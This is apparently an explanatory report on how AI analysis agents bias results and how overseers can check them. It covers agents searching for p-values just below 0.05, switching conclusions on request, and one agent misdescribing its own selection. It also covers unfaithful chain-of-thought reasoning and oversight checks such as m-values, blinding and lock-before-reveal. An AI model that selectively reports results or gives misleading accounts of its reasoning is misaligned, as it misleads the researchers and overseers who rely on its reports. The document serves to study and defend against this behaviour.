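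These numbers are weaker evidence of the analyses' quality than they seem, because the reviewers disagreed a lot. The AI and the majority of the experts gave the same verdict on 28 of the 40 analyses, which Miao and colleagues describe as moderate agreement. But if the AI passed 86% of those 40 and the experts passed 78%, random verdicts at those rates would also agree on about 28. Some of the accepted analyses may have had serious errors, and some of the rejected ones may have been sound.

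The reviewers also could not see the selection, because they were not given the 99 specifications that the agent had discarded. They read a structured summary of the outcome, sample, adjustments and method, which is roughly what a published article provides.

An auditor catches more when it can see the whole process. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), an AI auditor read the full record of each of nearly 5,000 analyses, including every command and intermediate result. It rejected 21 to 23% of runs when the analyst agent's prompt was neutral or only called the hypothesis plausible or implausible, and 53 to 57% when the prompt told the agent to look for supporting specifications. Many of the runs with that instruction still passed, and the prompts still shifted the conclusions among runs that passed.

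### Assigned beliefs and requests for support

One objection to Miao and colleagues' experiment is that the agent may only have been playing a part. They told it that it held strong views on immigration, which few users would do, and they began the prompt for every round by telling it to recall its perspective.

Other experiments support this objection. In Bertran and colleagues' study, agents were only modestly more likely to support a hypothesis when the prompt called it plausible rather than implausible. Support rates differed much more between the most sceptical prompt and one that openly encouraged fishing for results, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the data set.

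Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested both kinds of prompt on the immigration question, with the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, twenty times per prompt. The first prompt was neutral. The second added that the agent believed the hypothesis and favoured tougher immigration laws. The third told the agent to try alternative defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

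| Prompt | Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis | Codex runs that supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Request for confirming results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

In Alizadeh and colleagues' study, the stated belief changed which methods the agents used but had no detectable effect on their average estimates, and the small changes in their conclusions could easily be due to chance. The design may explain why this result differs from Miao and colleagues'. Alizadeh and colleagues mentioned the belief once, and their agents had to write a plan before running any analysis and then follow it. Miao and colleagues' agents were reminded of the belief every round and could react to a growing list of results. A belief has more opportunity to steer the analysis if the agent sees results while it is still choosing the method.

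Claude Code's response to the request for confirming results is more worrying, because its estimates barely changed. The share that were significantly negative rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, with wide margins of error, while its support for the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%. A reader who looked only at the numbers would have noticed almost nothing. In one run, Claude Code counted a result with a p-value of 0.10 in favour of the hypothesis. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect. By convention, researchers call results below 0.05 significant.)

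Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. With the neutral prompt, eleven of Claude Code's twenty plans stated in advance what would count as support, for example that at least four of six estimates had to be significantly negative. When the prompt asked for confirming results, only eight did, and at least ten of the twelve runs without a rule ended in support. But at least six of the eight runs with a rule also ended in support, whereas none did with the neutral prompt, so writing down a rule was not enough to prevent that result. Plans with strict counting rules like the one above fell from six to two, so the remaining rules were probably easier to satisfy.

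The same request to Codex had little effect on its results. Codex supported the hypothesis in two more runs than before, and the share of its estimates that were significantly negative stayed at about 24%. Testing one agent may therefore reveal little about another.

The effect of assigned beliefs may also be disappearing in newer models. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, repeated the immigration experiment with Miao and colleagues' prompts and a corrected version of the data. Their results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 were much the same as the original ones. Thirteen of eighteen agents assigned to oppose immigration reported significant negative effects, and nine of nineteen assigned to favour it reported significant positive ones. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief.

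Miao and colleagues report that the two groups' results differed by 5.7 in z-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors), but Gunsilius and colleagues read a difference of about 4.2 from the published chart and found 4.5 in their own repetition. All three figures are several times the 0.6 gap among human teams, so the correction matters little for Sonnet 4.6. For the two newer models, the differences were 0.4 and 0.2, in the opposite direction from the assigned beliefs.

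None of this refutes Yang's result, because his agents had no persona, only neutral instructions and the beliefs they had acquired in training. His four agents are older than the ones that ignored assigned beliefs, and we don't know whether newer agents also ignore a label such as "vaccine". Ignoring one is at least possible, since Yang found that GPT-5.6 Sol often applied one fixed analytical rule whether or not the intermediate results agreed with its beliefs.

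### P-values just below 0.05

The agents that ignored their assigned beliefs were still willing to search for a result. Gunsilius and colleagues created data from an imaginary trial of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" that could motivate the next study. Testing a single outcome chosen in advance would give a p-value below 0.05 about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a p-value below 0.05 54% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74%, GPT-6.1 Sol 88% and GPT-6 Luna 98%. Reporting the best of about 15 independent tests would produce the lowest of these rates, and reporting the best of about 76 would produce the highest.

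Many researchers might make this mild request, and reporting an exploratory finding is honest if it is labelled as exploratory. Most of these agents mentioned corrections for multiple tests somewhere in their reports. But depending on the agent, 31 to 85% of the reports with significant results opened without any concrete reason to doubt the finding, and the headline p-value was never corrected for multiple tests.

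A second test used real data from Card and Krueger's 1994 study, which compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. Gunsilius and colleagues drew 3,000 random samples of 150 restaurants and asked GPT-6 Luna for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify from each. The reported p-values clustered just below the arbitrary significance threshold of 0.05. A real effect of the minimum wage would make small p-values more common, but it can't explain this cluster, because the number of p-values should fall smoothly as they rise.

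The cluster came mostly from trying different specifications, including different ways to count employees. For each option, the researchers recomputed the agent's result with the main alternatives. The agent chose an option 2 to 12.6 times as often when that option gave the most significant result. Its choices also reflected judgment. It had a sensible default, the number of full-time-equivalent staff without managers, and chose it 39% of the time even when another measure would have given a more significant result.

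Two other AI systems reviewed these analyses and judged up to 99.5% of them methodologically sound. As with the immigration reports, nearly every analysis was acceptable on its own, and the distortion appeared only when the analyses were considered together.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no such selection on the restaurant data. It refused to lead with the strongest result, writing that picking the smallest p-value "from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". It had sometimes recognised the famous study, but disguising the data changed little. This restraint did not carry over to the trials with no effect, and the model reported significant results from most of them.

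This is selection for a strong result rather than for a prior belief, and the two can conflict. In a further test, a researcher at an imaginary think tank that favours immigration asked GPT-6 Luna for the most compelling finding for a policy brief. The agent tried six measures of support for welfare, found a negative effect for all of them, and led with the one that had "the clearest negative estimate", although that result was bad for the client's cause. During the search it described its further regressions as a check on breadth that would not influence its choice, so its own account of the selection was unreliable.

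### Freer inputs in a Fermi estimate

All these agents analysed data, but most written models for estimates and forecasts contain much less of it. No published study appears to have run Yang's comparison on Fermi estimates, so the effect there can only be inferred. The closest task to a Fermi estimate in Yang's study is the military one. The agents had to decide how much weight to give 31 historical cases, 76 expert assessments and 736 simulation runs, and combine them into one probability. The true probability was 58% under every label, but the agents gave Turkey a higher chance than China. Perhaps a forecaster who knows something about Cyprus and Taiwan should do the same. The evidence that the agents had skewed the analysis was weaker than in the medical task, possibly because there is no single correct way to weight such sources, which makes a deviation hard to identify.

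A Fermi estimate gives an agent fewer choices in one sense. The coffee program has three inputs, while Miao and colleagues' agents could vary seven aspects of each analysis. The agent also has no significance threshold like 0.05 to aim for, and it has little freedom over an input it copies from a reliable source.

But where an input is a guess, no data limit how far a belief can move it, and even small shifts can change the result a lot. Suppose one agent expects high coffee sales and another expects low sales, and each moves the middle of every range in the coffee program by half a standard deviation in the direction it expects. The first agent's program then gives a median of about 463,000 cups, twice the second's median of about 227,000.

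Taking the program's output as the final answer would at least prevent the kind of switch that Claude Code made between its estimates and its conclusion. The agent's prior belief could then affect the answer only through the inputs and the formula. It could still influence those if the agent sees the output before settling them, as it does in Squiggle AI. For example, an agent that expected 450,000 cups and saw 324,000 might recheck whether people really drink so little coffee, but it would probably have left the same inputs alone if it had expected 300,000.

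## What overseers can check beyond the finished model

An agent that expects high coffee sales can write a program that predicts them and looks reasonable on every line, and an overseer who only reads the code will probably accept it. The overseer can also change an input and rerun the program, which takes little effort but tests only the program as written. Finding out whether the agent chose that program because of the answer it gave takes extra runs, new data or rules set beforehand.

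### Changing one input

Suppose a café chain will enter the city only if people there buy more than 250,000 cups a day. The coffee program's median is 324,000, so the chain would enter, although 28% of the program's draws fall below 250,000. A sensitivity table shows which inputs could change that decision. Each row varies one input and holds the others at their medians (59%, 32% and 1.73 cups). The last column gives the break-even value, at which the program's median falls to 250,000.

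| Input | Range | Median cups, input at low end | Median cups, input at high end | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who drink coffee | 50–70% | 274,000 | 383,000 | 46% |
| Share of cups bought outside the home | 20–50% | 205,000 | 512,000 | 24% |
| Cups per drinker per day | 1–3 | 187,000 | 561,000 | 1.34 |

A reviewer doesn't need to check the share of coffee drinkers, because no value within its range would reverse the decision, but either of the other two inputs could.

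The break-even value is especially useful because it doesn't depend on the range the agent chose for the input. If the agent had narrowed cups per drinker to 1.5–2.5, the low end would give 281,000 cups and the decision would look safe. The break-even value would still be 1.34, so a reviewer who knew of a survey that found 1.2 cups would see that the decision might be wrong.

Changing one input at a time misses combinations that would reverse the decision. If people buy 28% of their cups outside the home and drink 1.5 cups a day, the estimate falls to 248,000 and the decision reverses, although neither change would reverse it alone. The table also doesn't cover factors that the program leaves out, but a reviewer can still ask how large such a factor would have to be to change the decision. Commuters and tourists only add sales, so they can't reverse this one. But if the question were whether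 sales are below 400,000, a 24% increase in sales from visitors would change the answer.

It isn't clear how many more mistakes people find when they can change a formula's inputs and rerun it. The apartment-price experiments tested people who could see a formula but couldn't do this.

### Removing a piece of evidence

For a forecast, the equivalent test is to delete one piece of evidence and recompute. The 37.5% forecast in the first example started from a base probability of 20%. One item then multiplied the odds by 3 and another multiplied them by 0.8. Without the favourable item the forecast is 16.7%, so that item contributes 20.8 percentage points. Without the unfavourable one it is 42.9%.

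Chen and colleagues' system calculates such a contribution for every item it keeps, without another call to the language model. The researchers did not test whether the contributions help people catch mistakes.

The contributions can look too small when several items agree. If the prior is 50% and three items each multiply the odds by 10, the forecast is 99.9%. Removing any one of them leaves 99.0%, so each seems to contribute less than one percentage point, although together they contribute almost 50. Measuring contributions in log odds avoids this problem. Overseers should also remove all the items from one source together, because otherwise a copy of a deleted item can keep its effect in the forecast.

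Removing a piece of evidence is a less reliable check when a language model combines the evidence itself, because its answers vary between runs and it may work out what is missing. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) deleted a gene from a biology data set and then asked agents a multiple-choice question about that gene. The agents found that none of the other three options fitted, so they chose the missing gene.

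### The m-value

These tests start from the program the agent submitted. Miao and colleagues, whose agents reached opposing conclusions when given opposing beliefs, propose a measure of how unusual a submitted analysis is. The *m-value* is the chance that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of plausible analyses with a result this low or lower) and (share with a result this high or higher)

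If 20 of 1,000 plausible analyses give a result as high as the reported one, the m-value is 0.04. Unlike a p-value, which reflects how the result of the same analysis might vary with different data, an m-value reflects how the result might vary if other analysts had worked with the same data.

Human researchers rarely record the analyses they discard, so Miao and colleagues had agents produce a reference set of analyses. On the immigration question they ran 60 agents: 20 with a persona that favoured immigration, 20 with one that opposed it and 20 with no stated view. The agents produced roughly 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 remained after quality checks and an AI review. The set cost about $100 and can be reused for any later claim about the same question and data.

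The middle 95% of the results ran from 5.3 standard errors below zero to 2.9 above it. Measured in estimated effects, this range was 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's own 95% interval, so the choice of analysis mattered more than the sampling error that researchers normally report.

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 specifications that 42 human teams had reported. If the teams had in effect drawn their analyses at random from the reference set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the teams and 16.7% for the agents.

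Selective reporting would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between the teams and the agents. About a fifth of the human specifications used a type of statistical model that the agents never used. The m-values also compare estimates divided by their standard errors, so a team that calculated smaller standard errors would get extreme m-values even if its estimates were ordinary. The 897 specifications are not independent, because each team contributed many.

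The m-value also depends on which analyses a reviewer counts as plausible. A reviewer who accepts only specifications based on the number of immigrants living in a country, which mostly gave negative results, will find a positive claim far more unusual than one who accepts only specifications based on arrivals. Replacing the agents with Codex, which runs on a different language model, made little difference, with 93% of the human results staying on the same side of 0.05, compared with about 77% expected by chance. This is reassuring, but changing the agent is a milder test than changing the list of acceptable methods.

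A small m-value doesn't show that a result is wrong. In Yang's medical task, one agent usually made the faulty adjustment when the harmful exposure was labelled as vaccination. If 98% of the analyses in a reference set contained the same mistake, a correct analysis that found more harm than any of those would have an m-value of 0.04 or less.

A large m-value doesn't rule out a search for significance either. On the immigration data, a positive result two standard errors above zero is just statistically significant and lies well inside the middle 95%. An agent that searched until its p-value fell just below 0.05, as GPT-6 Luna seems to have done with the restaurant data, could easily pass this check.

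One could apply the method to a Fermi estimate by having agents each write their own coffee program. It would take many programs, because an m-value of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.05 with 40 programs and about 0.01 with 1,000. At Squiggle AI's prices, 1,000 programs would cost $100 to $350.

### Fixing the analysis before the data arrive

An overseer can also prevent some selection instead of measuring it afterwards. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule called Lock Before Reveal. The data come in ten batches, and the agent must fix its analysis of each batch before seeing that batch's results. It may then use the results to improve its analysis of later batches, but not to redo earlier ones. The final estimate averages all ten batches, so the data used to improve the analysis still count toward the estimate.

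They tested the rule on simulated experiments built from real databases. Treatments were assigned at random and had no effect. Eleven language models each analysed 240 experiments and told an imaginary product team whether the effect was significant. The models could choose which facts about a customer's or product's past to adjust for. Such adjustments can make an estimate more precise.

A valid 95% interval should wrongly exclude zero 5% of the time. This happened in 9.6 to 12.5% of experiments, depending on the language model, when the agents could search the full data and choose what to report, and in 5.4 to 7.9% under the rule. The average under the rule was 6.8%, compared with 7.5% for the agents' first analyses, which they chose before seeing any results. The excess over 5% under the rule is probably chance, because in a larger check with 2,000 random assignments the intervals contained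 the true value 94.9 to 95.0% of the time.

The order of events made the difference, not better judgment by the agents. When the researchers took the analyses agents had proposed under the rule, ran them on the complete data and reported the most significant one, the false positive rate rose to between 8.8% and 12.1%.

Following the rule does not have to make the intervals wider. An agent that followed it and kept every adjustment that helped made them 13 to 17% narrower than with no adjustment. The usual safe method is to reserve some data for the search, and reserving three of the ten batches made the intervals 2 to 7% wider than with no adjustment.

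But the rule works only with data that the agent has not seen, which a public survey can't provide. It also only prevents the agent from choosing an analysis based on its results. In these experiments, random assignment kept even a poor adjustment from biasing the estimate. But an agent working on Yang's patient records could commit to the faulty adjustment in advance and still get the wrong answer.

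For a Fermi estimate, an overseer could require the agent to state the formula, the definitions and the source of each input before looking anything up. The agent could then no longer recheck only the inputs that gave an unwelcome answer. It should still be able to fix real errors, as long as it reports the result before and after each change. Results from He and colleagues make this seem worth trying, but they did not test it on Fermi estimates.

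### Preregistering for a later language model

Researchers sometimes use a language model to measure something, such as how strongly a news article supports an outcome. They can then try different prompts until they get the ratings they want. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest publishing the prompts, settings and analysis in advance, along with a rule for which future models qualify. The researchers then run the study on the first qualifying model released afterwards, so they can't have tuned the prompts on it.

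The researchers tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, language models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, when presumably none were. In the other, they compared food diaries from two consecutive days, where the second day should have had fewer calories about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. A false result on one model failed to recur on the next in 17 of 23 cases (73.9%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) for the diaries. In an experiment they preregistered in March 2026, six of the seven combinations that gave a false result on the previous model did not give one on the next.

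The diary result partly reflects a low threshold. A false result required choosing the second day in at least 53 of 100 comparisons, while a conventional significance test would require 59. About a quarter of all usable combinations reached 53, and a combination that had worked once was only slightly more likely to work again (27%). Tuning a prompt on the current model therefore gave almost no advantage on the next model, as the method is meant to ensure.

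The median wait for a new model from the four companies was 10.3 days, which is acceptable for a study but too long for most forecasts. Waiting also doesn't remove biases that successive language models share, which is a concern for Fermi estimates.

### Hiding the labels

If an agent's belief about vaccines affects its analysis, one remedy is to hide the fact that the data are about vaccines. Yang did this with the label "exposure X". Running an analysis both with and without the real label shows how much the label matters. Hiding the label doesn't ensure a correct answer, though. On the harmless exposure, GLM-5.2 made more errors without a label than when the label was vaccination.

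*Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) turned this comparison into a general tool, which runs the same request with names visible and with names replaced by codes, then compares the results. When Claude ranked the best 20 of 100 genes as targets for cancer drugs, hiding the names changed 16% of its choices on average. The figure was 35% for undervalued shares in the S&P 500 index. Claude ranked the gene KRAS first for colorectal cancer when names were visible, citing existing drugs against it that the data did not mention, but ranked it fifth when names were hidden.

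Some of these changes may be random, because Cuccarese ran each cancer ranking only once per version and did not compare two runs that both used names. But a few shares moved in the same direction in four of five repetitions, so chance can't easily explain all of the changes. He claims only that the comparison shows the influence of names, not that the coded version is more accurate. Both versions found all 11 approved drug targets.

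Replacing names with codes can also remove knowledge that the agent needs. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026) tested predictions of clinical outcomes. Accuracy was 84% with names alone, 78% with names and evidence, and 53% with coded names and evidence, which is about the same as always giving the most common answer. The agent seems to have relied heavily on prior knowledge associated with the names. But the codes also removed context needed to interpret the numbers, so the drop to 53% doesn't show that the agent ignored the evidence.

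An agent may still recognise what a code stands for. For example, it could identify KRAS from a mutation rate of 42% in colorectal tumours, even with the gene's name hidden. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Claude models that had no data scored 85% when gene names were visible and 22% when they were hidden, which is close to guessing among four options. The 22% figure excludes one question that the models could still answer because they recognised the study from its background description.

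For the coffee program, the overseer can hide the purpose of an estimate by asking a separate agent for only the range of cups per drinker, without mentioning the café chain, the total or the 250,000 threshold. Hiding the labels as well makes little sense, because the agent needs to know it is estimating cups of coffee.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Overseers may not learn why an agent chose its inputs by reading its explanation, because written reasoning often leaves out what influenced an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes tests in which reordering multiple-choice options lowered accuracy by up to 36%, yet the explanations never mentioned the order. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews tests with hints planted in the prompt, in which models trained to reason by reinforcement learning mentioned relying on the hint less than 20% of the time.

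Cox and colleagues found that a language model's reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to get the answer, and studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) support this. So the explanation for a guess about coffee consumption deserves less trust than a long calculation.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that the final step from reasoning to answer was less faithful when the language model was less certain, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.80. However, unfaithful reasoning had no consistent link with wrong answers, so an overseer who catches an agent giving a false reason can't conclude from that alone that its number is wrong.

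Overseers can make better use of the reasoning by testing it. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factors that a language model called decisive and checking whether its behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. For example, if an agent says it chose 1 to 3 cups because of a survey, the overseer can alter the survey's figures and ask again. This test won't reveal influences that the agent never mentioned. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found cases where the reasoning contained no false explanation but still couldn't be used to predict what the model did.

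An overseer can confirm how an output was computed by rerunning the code and checking that the agent reported its result unchanged. In *JockeyBench* (2026), a test of forecasting on horse races with coded names, agents save a program that later makes the forecasts without a language model. If an agent remembered who won a race, it could use that knowledge only by writing it into the program, where an auditor could find it.

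The code doesn't show why the agent chose its inputs. In the coffee program, `draw(1, 3)` fully determines how the number of cups per drinker affects the result, but a comment beside it that cites typical habits is just more written reasoning. An overseer would be suspicious of a horse's name in a forecasting program but could not tell a convenient range from any other.

### Costs and blind spots

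The checks differ more in what they miss than in what they cost.

| Check | Main cost | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Change one input | Seconds | A factor that nobody thought of |
| Remove one piece of evidence | Seconds with a fixed formula | Evidence that the agent never collected |
| m-value | About $100 for the immigration question | A mistake that most of the sampled analyses share |
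| Fix the analysis in advance | Data that the agent has not seen | A faulty method chosen before the data arrive |
| Preregister for a later model | A median wait of about ten days | A bias that successive models share |
| Hide the labels | A second run and some useful context | A faulty method that the agent uses under any label |
| Read the reasoning | Reading time | An influence that the agent does not mention |

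Break-even values are the best place to start, because they show whether the more time-consuming checks are worth doing. If no plausible input values, alone or in combination, would change the decision, the agent's reasons for choosing its values matter little, and the overseer can spend the remaining time on the formula and what it leaves out.
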